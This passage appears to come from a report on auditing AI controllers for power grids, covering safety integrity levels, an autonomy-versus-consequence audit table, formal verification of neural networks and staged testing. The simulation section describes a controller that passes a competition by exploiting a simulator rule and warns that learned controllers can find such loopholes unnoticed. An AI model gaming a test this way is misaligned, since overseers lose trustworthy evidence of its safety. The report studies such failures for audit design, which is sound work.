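The same relation gives the reliability the device needs. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the rule for functions that are seldom needed, which is to divide the tolerable rate of harmful events by the rate at which the function has to act. For the battery, that is 0.01 divided by 10.5, so the device may miss about one dangerous order in 1,050. In the first column of the SIL table, this would be SIL 3.

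But Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial safety equipment, puts the boundary between the two columns at one demand a year, and this device would have to act about ten times a year, so the second column applies. A device that fails dangerously once in 100 years is good enough there, and that is SIL 1. The two answers describe much the same device. Dangerous orders arrive about every five weeks, so a broken device soon lets one through. If the utility then repairs it, the device will miss only about one order in a thousand over the long run. An auditor who finds a SIL on a data sheet should ask which column it came from.

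The formula counts overloads rather than blackouts, which relays and the other lines can still prevent. If one overload in 200 led to a blackout, 10.5 overloads a year would produce the 5% yearly chance assumed in the earlier cost calculation. The formula also does not count harm that builds up over many individually acceptable settings, such as when the network drains the battery during the afternoon.

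An average can also hide clusters of errors. A faulty meter might cause 12 bad settings in one hour and none for the rest of the year. That is about the same yearly total as ten errors spread over the year, but it is much more dangerous because the conductor has no time to cool.

Worse, the check may fail for the same reason as the network. Suppose a bad demand meter causes half of the dangerous errors, and the safety device reads the same meter. The device will miss that half however well its maker built it, and more than five overloads a year will get through. The auditor should trace the wiring before accepting any figure for the share of errors the device catches.

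### A table of autonomy and consequence

The next table combines COGNITO's four levels of consequence with the autonomy levels to illustrate how a regulator could set the depth of audit. No regulator has adopted this scheme.

| Autonomy | Low: lost efficiency | Moderate: costly disruption, little danger | High: long outage, damaged equipment or injury | Highest: failure that could cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
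| Informs or recommends (0–1) | Register entry | Self-assessment | Self-assessment if staff verify the output, otherwise independent audit | Independent audit |
| Acts after approval (2) | Register entry | Self-assessment | Independent audit, including how operators approve actions | Independent audit, plus a proof or a separate safety limit |
| Acts unless stopped, or alone (3–4) | Self-assessment | Independent audit | Independent audit, plus a proof or a separate safety limit | The same, completed before use |

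A register entry means the reporting duty described earlier, and self-assessment and independent audit keep their earlier meanings. Where the table calls for a proof, formal verification should cover the most important limit, such as the 100 MW limit on the line. If the network is too large or complicated to verify this way, the utility should fit a safety limit that the auditor can test.

Auditors should first rate the consequence as if nothing caught the AI's error, as engineers do under IEC 61508. They should count a safeguard only after checking that it works and does not depend on the same data as the AI. Otherwise a utility could place almost any system in the first column by citing its relays.

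On that basis the battery network starts in the bottom row under "High", because it could overheat the line and black out the district. If the auditor tests the safety device and finds it sound, the remaining danger is that the network drains the battery too early and the utility has to cut off some customers temporarily. That is closer to "Moderate", so the network needs an independent audit but no proof. A model that a vendor sells to fifty owners belongs under "Highest", which calls for an audit before use.

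FirstEnergy's alarm software would be in the top row under "Highest". An independent audit would have been justified even though the program never operated a switch. An AI that adjusts the heating in a utility's own offices acts alone, but its worst ordinary error would leave a meeting room cold, so a self-assessment would be enough.

The boundaries between cells are judgements, and cheaper methods of proof would justify moving the stricter requirements to the left. A utility's ability to manage the risk of a use also matters, and Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the online version of COGNITO, treats it separately from the risk itself. A utility with nobody who can retrain or even monitor its model may need a deeper audit than another that runs the same model. Jones and colleagues also advise extended validation when a high-consequence use relies on technology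 that few utilities have tried.

### Whether autonomy is a good guide

The main argument for auditing more autonomous systems more deeply is that people have less time to stop their mistakes. An operator who has to approve an action has a chance to stop it, but an AI system that acts alone may overload a line before anyone looks. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, argues that faster control of the grid requires decisions that people can certify in advance and that stay within the grid's limits by design.

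*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes a scale for AI agents in organisations, adds that as agents gain wider scope, failures come more often from mistakes in design or specification than in execution. Draining the battery too early is one such failure, because the network keeps to the 100 MW limit but has no rule about saving charge for the evening. At level 4, the auditor therefore has to examine the instructions as closely as the network's compliance with them.

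Advisory tools can also steer decisions, which is a serious problem for any rule based on autonomy alone. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify such systems, people risk relying too much on AI even at the lowest level of autonomy. For example, operators have no practical way to check a recalculated line rating, so close to 100% of ratings that are too high go uncaught, as do errors in the unchecked battery network. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

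The formula already allows for this if auditors measure the share of errors caught rather than assume it from the autonomy level. They can look at how often operators reject the tool's advice, how long they take to decide, and whether they have any other source of information. Design can also help. GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against several plans, so they have to compare the plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both blind trust and blind rejection. This is reasonable, but an auditor should still check what TenneT's operators do when they are busy.

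Other critics could say that consequence matters so much more than autonomy that auditors should ignore autonomy, as IEC 61508 does. For example, suppose an AI that runs a building's heating makes ten bad decisions a year at $100 each, while an advisory tool misleads operators into a $4 million blackout once in 50 years. The advisory tool has much less autonomy, but its errors cost an average of $80,000 a year, 80 times as much as the heating AI's $1,000.

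*Separating Capability from Permission* also stresses reversibility. A programmer can reverse an AI's change to a code file, but nobody can recall a command that has already altered a chemical process. The battery falls between these cases because an operator can reverse a setting in seconds but cannot put back the charge already used or straighten an overheated conductor.

Consequence should therefore carry more weight than autonomy, as it does in the table, where a system that only informs can need an independent audit and one that acts alone can need only a self-assessment. Autonomy should still count because it affects how many errors people can catch and how quickly harm follows, and it determines what the auditor should examine. At level 2 the auditor should spend much of the effort on the approvals, but at level 4 there are none to examine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework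 (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, likewise calls for stricter controls at higher autonomy but treats autonomy as one part of the assessment.

Autonomy can also gradually increase after the audit. The best evidence comes from programming, where The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of people who use its coding assistant, Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and they gave it more freedom as they gained experience. This may be partly because the product improved and users had good grounds to trust it. Programmers can also undo most mistakes, so control-room staff may well be more careful. But an operator who has approved a thousand sound battery settings in a row is also tempted to stop reading them.

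Changing a system's level of autonomy may require no new software. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes how researchers trained an AI agent to control a power grid by itself, then used it to advise operators instead. It produced recommendations in under three seconds, and none took effect until an operator confirmed it. The same model could therefore sit at level 1 or level 4, depending on how a utility connected it, and a vendor or an impatient manager could later change that connection.

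*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, and proposes certificates of autonomy. An audit report could act as such a certificate by stating the highest level it covers. If a tool only makes recommendations, the utility can enforce that limit by denying it permission to send commands. Software at level 2 needs that permission to act after approval, so the auditor should instead set a threshold in advance, such as operators confirming more than 95% of settings in under two seconds. If the threshold is crossed, the utility should treat the system as if it acted alone and have it audited at that level.

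The hardest problem for the table is that many systems that look harmless individually can fail together. Suppose fifty utilities, each with a peak demand of 1,000 MW, buy the same demand forecast, and on one unusually hot evening it is 3% too low for all of them. Each utility is short by 30 MW, which it could normally buy from a neighbour, but the neighbours are short too and have nothing to sell. The total shortfall is 1,500 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each utility's auditor would have correctly rated the forecast as informing only, with low or moderate consequence for that utility.

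The formula also doesn't distinguish independent errors from simultaneous ones. Fifty battery networks with one dangerous error in 10,000 would make about 526 dangerous errors a year. If the errors were independent, the grid would face 526 small problems at different times, but if all the networks erred at once, it would face about ten events, each fifty times as large, which could exceed its reserves.

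The remedy is to rate the consequence of a shared model for all its users together, as the British proposal on smart appliances would do with its 300 MW threshold. The forecast would then move to the right-hand side of the table and receive one thorough independent audit, with a short check at each utility. The vendor or a regulator that keeps a register can do this rating, but a single utility cannot, because it does not know who else has bought the forecast.

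## Proving what a neural network will do

No test of reasonable length can confirm that an unchecked battery network meets its target of about one dangerous error in 10 million decisions. Trying every input is also infeasible. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues point out in *Closing the Loop* (2022) that ten values for each of ten inputs already make 10 billion combinations. They add that good results on test data don't indicate how a network will behave on untested inputs.

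Formal verification also covers those inputs. It is possible because a trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations. Its owner may not be able to explain why the numbers in it have the values they do, but anyone with the file can calculate their effect.

### A proof by hand

To verify a network, an engineer states the property it must have, fixes the range of inputs, writes the network as equations and searches for the worst case. A toy version of the battery network, with demand as its only input, is small enough to verify on paper.

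Let *d* be demand, scaled so that 0 means 70 MW and 1 means 115 MW. The network has two internal units and one output, the battery's discharge *b* in megawatts:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − 2*d*)

*b* = 20*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

Each *h* is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most of the networks in the studies below consist of hundreds of these. The property is that the flow on the line, 70 + 45*d* − *b*, never exceeds 100 MW, and the range is every *d* from 0 to 1.

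The crudest approach is to bound each part separately. Over this range *h*₁ and *h*₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so *b* is at least 0 and the flow is at most 70 + 45 − 0 = 115 MW. This bound is too loose to show whether the flow stays below 100 MW. It combines the highest demand with the lowest discharge, which never occur together, because the network sets the discharge to the full 20 MW when *d* is 1.

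Splitting the range at *d* = 0.5, where both units switch, removes the impossible combination.

- From 0 to 0.5, *h*₁ is zero and the flow is 65 + 55*d*. It is highest at *d* = 0.5, where it reaches 92.5 MW.
- From 0.5 to 1, *h*₂ is zero and the flow is 90 + 5*d*. It is highest at *d* = 1, where it reaches 95 MW.

The two pieces cover the whole range, so the flow never exceeds 95 MW for any demand between 70 and 115 MW.

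The proof does not apply outside that range. At *d* = 1.2, demand is 124 MW. The network sets the battery's output to 28 MW, but the battery can supply only 20 MW, so the line carries 104 MW. An engineer could extend the proof to a demand of 120 MW by including the battery's limit in the equations. Above 120 MW, no setting can keep the line within its limit. An auditor should compare the range in any proof with the highest demand the district has had and the highest it could plausibly have, and find out what the controller does when a reading falls outside that range.

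### Exact methods and faster bounds

Splitting by hand soon becomes impossible. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 150 of them has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, a 46-digit number. Engineers use software for the search, and it can be either exact or fast.

The exact method turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, were the first to use it on neural networks for power systems. Take a unit with input *x* and output *z* = max(0, *x*), where *x* is certain to lie between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U*. Add a variable *r* that can only be 0 or 1, and require that

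*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x*, *z* ≤ *U r*, *z* ≤ *x* − *L*(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0, the first and third conditions force *z* to be 0. If *r* is 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *x*. The four conditions therefore reproduce the unit exactly. For *h*₁ in the toy network, *x* is 2*d* − 1, *L* is −1 and *U* is 1, so the last two conditions become *h*₁ ≤ *r* and *h*₁ ≤ 2*d* − *r*.

With similar conditions for *h*₂, a solver can maximise 70 + 45*d* − 20*h*₁ − 5*h*₂, and it returns 95 MW at *d* = 1. If the maximum were above 100 MW, the solver would return the demand that causes it, and the vendor could run that case on the real controller. The solver still must search combinations of on and off, but it can discard a whole group once it shows that none is worse than the worst case found so far. It discards more when *L* and *U* are close to the true extremes.

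Faster tools replace each ReLU with a straight line that never rises above it. In the toy network, *h*₁ is never below 2*d* − 1 and *h*₂ is never below 0. The flow is therefore at most 70 + 45*d* − 20(2*d* − 1), which simplifies to 90 + 5*d* and never exceeds 95 MW. This proves the property without splitting. But the bound depends on which line is used, because *h*₁ is also never below any fixed fraction of 2*d* − 1.

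| Line used in place of *h*₁ | Highest flow it allows | Proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 MW | No |
| Half of 2*d* − 1 | 105 MW | No |
| All of 2*d* − 1 | 95 MW | Yes |

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It carries straight-line bounds through the layers, adjusts their slopes to tighten the result, and splits the problem where the bounds are still inconclusive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on the tool for control engineers.

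*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) distinguishes complete verifiers, which settle any question if they have enough time, from incomplete ones, which may never settle it. In practice, even a complete verifier can run out of time and return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains for α,β-CROWN. "Unknown" means only that the verifier has found neither a proof nor a violation, so an auditor must not treat it as a pass.

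A third approach starts from tests. If an output cannot change faster than a known rate, a test at one point also limits the output nearby. Adding up the toy network's weights (45 + 40 + 10) shows that the flow changes by at most 95 MW per unit of *d*. Eleven tests, at intervals of 0.1 from *d* = 0 to 1, give a highest flow of 95 MW. No demand in the range is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the flow cannot exceed 95 + 4.75 = 99.75 MW. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses limits on the rate of change to certify a network that predicts flows after equipment fails. Evenly spaced tests like these are only practical with very few inputs, since ten inputs would need 26 billion tests.

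### What researchers have proved about grid networks

Most of the published evidence on electricity comes from one research group at the Technical University of Denmark and its partners. They use standard test grids, not live ones. They measure a grid's size by its number of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect.

In the 2019 study, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis examined networks that label a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe under rules such as N-1. For a 162-bus grid, they trained a network with four layers of 100 ReLUs, and the solver had returned no answer after 50 minutes. They then retrained the network with 80% of its weights set to zero. The new network was just as accurate, and the solver finished in under a minute. A vendor can therefore design a network to be easier to verify.

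That study also shows how a valid proof can confirm a mistake. On a 9-bus grid, the researchers calculated how far generation and demand could rise from their lowest values while the network still labelled every point safe. For the network with most weights set to zero, this region was slightly larger than the truly safe one, so the proof held even though the network mislabelled some unsafe points near the edge. An auditor needs proof of a property of the grid itself, such as a flow staying below its limit, rather than proof of how the network labels it.

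Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) moved closer to this in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks, each with three layers of 50 ReLUs, to imitate optimal power flow calculations, which find the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. They let every customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and compared the worst line overload among 100,000 sampled cases with the worst that the solver could prove possible. The table gives averages over five networks for each grid.

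| Buses | Worst overload among samples (MW) | Proved worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, 100,000 samples had missed an overload more than 30 times as large as any they contained. Someone who relied on the samples might have accepted the network. For the 57-bus grid, the solver proved that no demand in the range could overload any line. The work took less than five minutes on a laptop for the average network.

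The worst cases lay at the edges of the input range. When Venzke and colleagues trained networks on the full range but used them only on the middle, leaving out 8 percentage points at each end, all the worst cases on the three grids they examined fell by more than 80%. A battery vendor could do the same by training on demand well above what the district is likely to reach. The study uses the DC approximation, which treats voltages as constant, so its proofs do not cover voltage problems and its flows are approximate.

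Larger networks needed faster tools. In 2023 Chevalier and colleagues tested a network with 1,000 ReLUs in ten layers, trained on a 300-bus grid. They wanted to check all 68 generator limits at once, and used the identity

min(*x*, *y*) = *x* − max(0, *x* − *y*),

which lets a ReLU pick out the smaller of two safety margins. Repeating it pair by pair reduces 68 margins to the smallest one, inside the network itself. With this change, α,β-CROWN finished a proof in 18 seconds that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not finished in an hour.

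But the researchers obtained that proof only after raising every generator limit by 20%. At the real limits, and even at 110% of them, the tool found violations within about six seconds, so an auditor using it would have quickly found that the network fails. The same paper also attempted an N-1 proof, but only for a toy grid with four buses and a network with four ReLUs.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full equations, with varying voltages, on grids of up to 793 buses. They added the calculated worst case to the quantity that training reduces, so the network learned to avoid large violations everywhere, not just at the training examples. On the largest grid, this lowered the bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. On the 57-bus grid, it eliminated line overloads.

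The abstract states that the researchers verified all operational constraints, which a buyer could easily misread. They calculated a guaranteed ceiling for every kind of violation, but many of the ceilings are far above zero. The ceiling for voltage violations is 35% of normal voltage. A violation that large would be disastrous on a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure may have to fall further before utilities can use such networks widely. The true worst case may be much smaller, because the tool had at most five minutes to calculate each ceiling. The largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 5%, so the true worst case is between 5% and 35%.

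The new training also made the networks' predictions match customer demand less closely. The networks predict the voltage at every bus, and those voltages imply how much power each customer receives. On the 793-bus grid, the implied power matched actual demand at individual buses to 89.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with the new method. The proofs therefore apply to a predicted grid in which customers do not receive exactly the power they demand. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional calculation. That calculation balances supply and demand exactly, but their tools could not prove anything about line flows in this design.

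Some researchers check a network's actions instead of proving anything about the network itself. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) treats the controller as a black box and tests its actions afterwards with full power-flow calculations, which gives a statistical guarantee. This suits networks that are too large to verify or whose vendors will not share the file.

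### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The best public evidence on this comes from a yearly competition in which the organisers run rival tools on the same problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 24 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in that track, or 94%.

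Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include some artificial problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples.

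An auditor can reduce the risk by running two tools that different teams wrote. New tools are becoming easier to build. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished as runner-up, settling 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. A better solution would be for each tool to print its proof in a form that a small, simple program can check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal for the competition.

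Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while a controller rounds at every step. A violation very close to the limit can therefore appear on one computer and not on another. The organisers accept a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 in a network's output without penalty. Rounding makes no difference to the toy battery, with its 5 MW margin, but an auditor should be suspicious of a proof that passes by a tiny margin.

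One set of problems in the competition concerns optimal power flow, using networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters (the numbers set by training) and up to 402 inputs. Its 69 questions are about what happens when demand varies around a pattern already known to have a solution. A proof for demand around one such pattern is much narrower than a proof for all demand between 60% and 100%, as in the Danish work of 2020. When a vendor reports that its network passed verification, the auditor should ask what range of demand the proof covered.

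### Proofs of ordinary control software

Engineers verified ordinary programs long before they verified neural networks. One method is model checking, in which software works out every state that control logic can reach and looks for forbidden ones. Logic with 20 on-off signals has about a million states, which a computer can go through quickly. If a forbidden state is reachable, the tool prints the steps that lead to it.

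VTT, Finland's state research centre, has used model checking for well over a decade on the logic of safety systems in Finnish nuclear plants, and has found design faults that earlier reviews had missed. The method suits this work because the logic is modular and the requirements are easy to write down, such as the requirement that a pump start whenever two of three sensors detect low pressure. An engineer who finds a fault can trace it to a particular connection and correct it. With a neural network, a counterexample shows that something is wrong but not which of thousands of weights to change, so the vendor usually has to retrain the network.

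Proofs about larger programs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, the standard example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs. A separate program can check these proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

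This matters for the battery because most of its software is ordinary code that reads the meter, passes the reading to the neural network and sends the order. Proofs about that code may soon cost little, but the properties proved are narrow. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, for inputs up to a set size. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in 2003 because two processes used the same data at the same time, a bug that a proof of this kind would have missed because it cannot occur in a single-threaded program.

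### The property and the model of the world

Some researchers want such guarantees for AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. In the toy proof, the world model is the equation for the flow, the specification is the 100 MW limit, and the verifier is the split at *d* = 0.5.

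Critics think the mathematics is the easy part. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI behaves in the physical world, and that people can hope at most for proofs about rough approximations of that world over short periods. On this view, a proof replaces uncertainty about the network with uncertainty about the property being proved and the world model, which people may stop looking for.

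The toy network is a good example for the critics. It never charges the battery, and it discharges it at 5 MW even at the lowest demand, when the line has plenty of room. After some hours the battery is empty and delivers nothing when the network orders 20 MW, so at *d* = 1 the line carries 115 MW. The proof's arithmetic is correct, but its equation assumes that the battery always delivers what the network orders.

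Defenders of proof would reply that the engineer should add the battery's charge to the model and prove that it never falls below some reserve, whatever demand does within the stated range. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* looks for guarantees of this kind in the form of forward-invariant sets, which are regions that a system cannot leave once it is inside. The toy network would immediately fail the reserve requirement, since five minutes at 20 MW uses 1.67 MWh and nothing recharges the battery. The 2026 competition included similar problems, but only for control tasks with two to six changing quantities.

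The proof can also cover measurement error. Suppose demand is 115 MW but the meter reads 109 MW. The network then orders only 14.7 MW, and the line carries 100.3 MW. If the meter is known to be wrong by at most 5 MW, an engineer can prove the property for every true demand in the range combined with every error up to that size. The highest flow is then 99.4 MW, so the toy network still passes.

All this helps only with problems that somebody has thought of. The engineer who forgot the battery's charge would have received a valid proof without any warning about the omission. For an AI system with open-ended tasks, nobody could list everything that matters, and the critics seem right that a convincing world model is far off. Electricity is a much more favourable case, because engineers have used the power-flow equations for decades and compare them with measurements every day, and many of the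 properties are limits that the utility has already written down. For a battery on one line, the remaining assumptions fit on a page, and an auditor can check each of them.

### Language models that act as agents

The networks in these proofs are far smaller than large language models. The 2026 competition included two small transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger. Size alone does not determine whether verification is feasible, because another network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the 18 questions about it concerned small changes to images.

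It is also hard to state a property about text. Researchers have got as far as the competition's language problems, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The researchers rewrite a sentence in many ways, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class.

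This can make a filter more dependable, but the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new wording of the same question may also fall outside the box that the proof covers. No one knows how to prove that an operator's AI assistant will give sound advice about a switching plan, or that a cleverly worded document cannot mislead it.

Utilities can prove more about the software around the model than about the model itself. For example, an agent might be allowed to read measurements and draft switching plans but not to operate equipment. The program that grants it access is ordinary code, so a proof could show that no output of the agent reaches a circuit breaker.

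A proof about an agent's permissions has to cover combinations of actions. A rule might let an agent disconnect any one of three lines for maintenance, because the grid can survive the loss of one. If the program checks each request separately, the agent could disconnect all three. The property to prove should be that no more than one line is ever out at the agent's request, and the program must keep count. Even then, the proof would not prevent a level 1 assistant from persuading an operator to make the same mistake by hand.

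### Where a law could require proof

A legal duty to prove safety is reasonable only where someone can state the safety property precisely and current tools can prove or disprove it. The table shows whether the main kinds of system meet both conditions.

| System | A property that somebody can state | What a law could reasonably require |
|---|---|---|
| Battery network that acts alone | The line stays at or below 100 MW at any demand up to 120 MW | A proof, or a separate safety limit |
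| Network that replaces optimal power flow on a large grid | Lines, voltages and generators stay within their limits | A guaranteed worst case, and a conventional check of each result before use |
| Demand forecast | Minor conditions only, such as never predicting negative demand | No proof |
| Image recognition for inspections | Slight changes in brightness do not alter the label | No proof |
| Agent based on a language model | It cannot send commands without permission | A proof about the permission software only |

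Nobody can prove that a demand forecast will be accurate, because its accuracy depends on what customers do tomorrow, and no equation describes that. Image recognition can't be proved correct either, because nobody can define a cracked insulator in terms of pixels. For the large grid, a law requiring zero violations would currently ban nearly every network in the published studies. Requiring disclosure of the worst-case figure would still be useful, because buyers could use it to compare products.

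For the battery, the regulator should set the property to be proved and the range over which it must hold. If the vendor chose the range, it could prove the line safe for demand up to 97 MW, which is true of a line rated at 100 MW even if the battery does nothing. The law should also count a verifier's result of "unknown" as a failure and make the vendor list its assumptions about the meter, the battery's charge and the line's limit, so that an auditor can check them on site. The vendor would also have to give the auditor the neural network file.

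Such a rule would push vendors towards small, simple networks. A task that really needs a large network could rely on the safety limit instead, which would address complaints that the rule holds back better technology. For the tasks in the published studies, simplifying the network has reduced accuracy only slightly. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80% of the weights in their 9-bus network to zero, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, and the average proof time fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3.

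## Testing what cannot be proved

An auditor has to test the meter, the controller's wiring and the operators, because a proof about the battery network does not cover them. The auditor also has to test forecasts, image recognition and language models, because little can be proved about them.

The tests run from the safest to the riskiest: replay of past data, simulation, hardware in the loop, shadow running and limited live use. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2023), a report by a working group of relay and grid-control specialists, likewise lists progressive implementation among its criteria for accepting AI in the field, along with redundancy and tests of the main risk scenarios.

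Before the first test, the auditor should write down what counts as a failure. For the battery, a failure could be any setting that overloads the line when another would not have, or any evening when the battery is too empty to help. Without an agreed definition, the vendor can explain away each bad result as it appears.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, the auditor feeds recorded demand and weather to the network and calculates what its settings would have done. Replaying a year of records produces 105,120 settings and takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

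If an older controller was running the battery when the records were made, the recorded flow on the line reflects the battery's output, so the auditor has to add that output to the flow to recover the demand (*D* = *F* + *B*). The auditor also has to recalculate the battery's charge after each of the network's orders, because the recorded charge reflects the old controller's orders. Without that step, a network that drains the battery by late afternoon will look safe.

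A good result shows that the network would have coped with that year, but it means much less if the vendor trained the network on data from the same year. The auditor should hold back whole months, including the hottest, or use records the vendor has never seen. Holding back a random tenth of the records does not help, because the reading at 17:05 is nearly a copy of the one at 17:00.

Even then, Stiasny and colleagues warn that past data can lead people to trust a model too much if conditions in service differ. If demand never passed 98 MW in the recorded year, the replay contains no evening when the line needed the battery. The report should therefore give the highest recorded demand next to the result.

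### Simulation and the grid-control competitions

A simulator can produce events that the records lack, such as demand of 118 MW, a meter stuck at 90 MW, or a battery that delivers half the power ordered. The auditor can also combine these events, since heat often causes several problems on the same evening.

The best public evidence on learned controllers in simulation comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Entrants write a program that runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of generators, and it must keep the grid working while lines fail.

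Learned controllers now do well on the smallest of these grids, which has 14 buses. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes one that searches through possible sequences of actions, like the game-playing program AlphaZero. It kept the grid running for 98.43% of a 28-day scenario on average, compared with 10.5% for a program that did nothing.

Larger grids are much harder to control. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested standard learning algorithms on a month-long task. The best kept the 14-bus grid running for 99% of the month, but kept grids with 118 buses running for no more than 28% of it. These were general-purpose algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, and specialised controllers do better.

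One of the strongest recent results comes from *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026). Its controller completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios on a 118-bus grid, so about one week in 11 ended in failure. The scenarios are deliberately harsh, with simulated attacks that disconnect lines without warning. But the controller does not depend on machine learning. It proposes actions using optimisation and prepared lists, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. The researchers tried adding learned components at three points and found no detectable benefit.

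In an earlier comparison, reported in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a "greedy" program also kept a 14-bus grid safer than a learned one, but ran more slowly. A utility offered a neural network for this job should therefore ask how it compares with a plain search by simulation.

The November result also shows how a controller can pass a simulation for the wrong reason. The competition's software cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions when the grid is not too heavily loaded. In 764 test runs on the researchers' own computers, 62 attacks took place. When they turned off this tactic, attacks rose to 2,378 and completed runs fell from 706 to 679. Disconnecting a line does not prevent a real storm, and a grid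 with three lines already out has less spare capacity.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the tactic on purpose and reported it, but a learning algorithm can find such a loophole without anybody noticing. If a battery simulator refilled the battery every midnight, for example, the network could learn to empty it every evening, and the real battery would start the next day empty. The auditor should count the faults that actually struck during the test as well as the runs the controller survived.

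Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their simulator. It uses synthetic data, chooses failures at random instead of checking the loss of every element, and disconnects overloaded lines where real operators would work to prevent the overload. Real grids can also be larger, with thousands of buses. In most simulations, one program controls the whole grid, but *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for several controllers on one grid. An auditor can check any simulator by running it with a real day's demand and switching, then comparing the calculated flows with those the utility measured.

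### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The computer sends the controller meter signals and receives its commands, so the test covers the controller's wiring, clock and software as well as the network.

Many faults arise where two components meet. In the battery equation, a positive *B* means discharging, whereas Krame Kadurha and colleagues use positive values for charging. If the network used one convention and the battery the other, an order to discharge at 12 MW would make the battery charge at 12 MW, and a demand of 112 MW would put 124 MW on the line. A proof about the network would not reveal this, but a hardware test would within minutes.

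Software can also behave differently on another computer. In their own tests, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' program calculated the effects of its actions using the grid's current layout. On the competition's platform, it calculated them as if the grid still had its original layout, though it performed well anyway.

The auditor should also cut, freeze and delay the meter signal, and restart the controller halfway through a hot evening. Response times need testing too, and the slowest is more informative than the average. In the competition, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. A delay that long is harmless when settings change every five minutes, but far too slow for a relay.

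A pass shows that the equipment carries out the network's commands and survives the faults on the auditor's list. It provides little evidence about rare errors, because the test runs in real time and produces only 2,016 settings a week. The grid is also still simulated, so any errors in the simulator can affect the result.

### Shadow running

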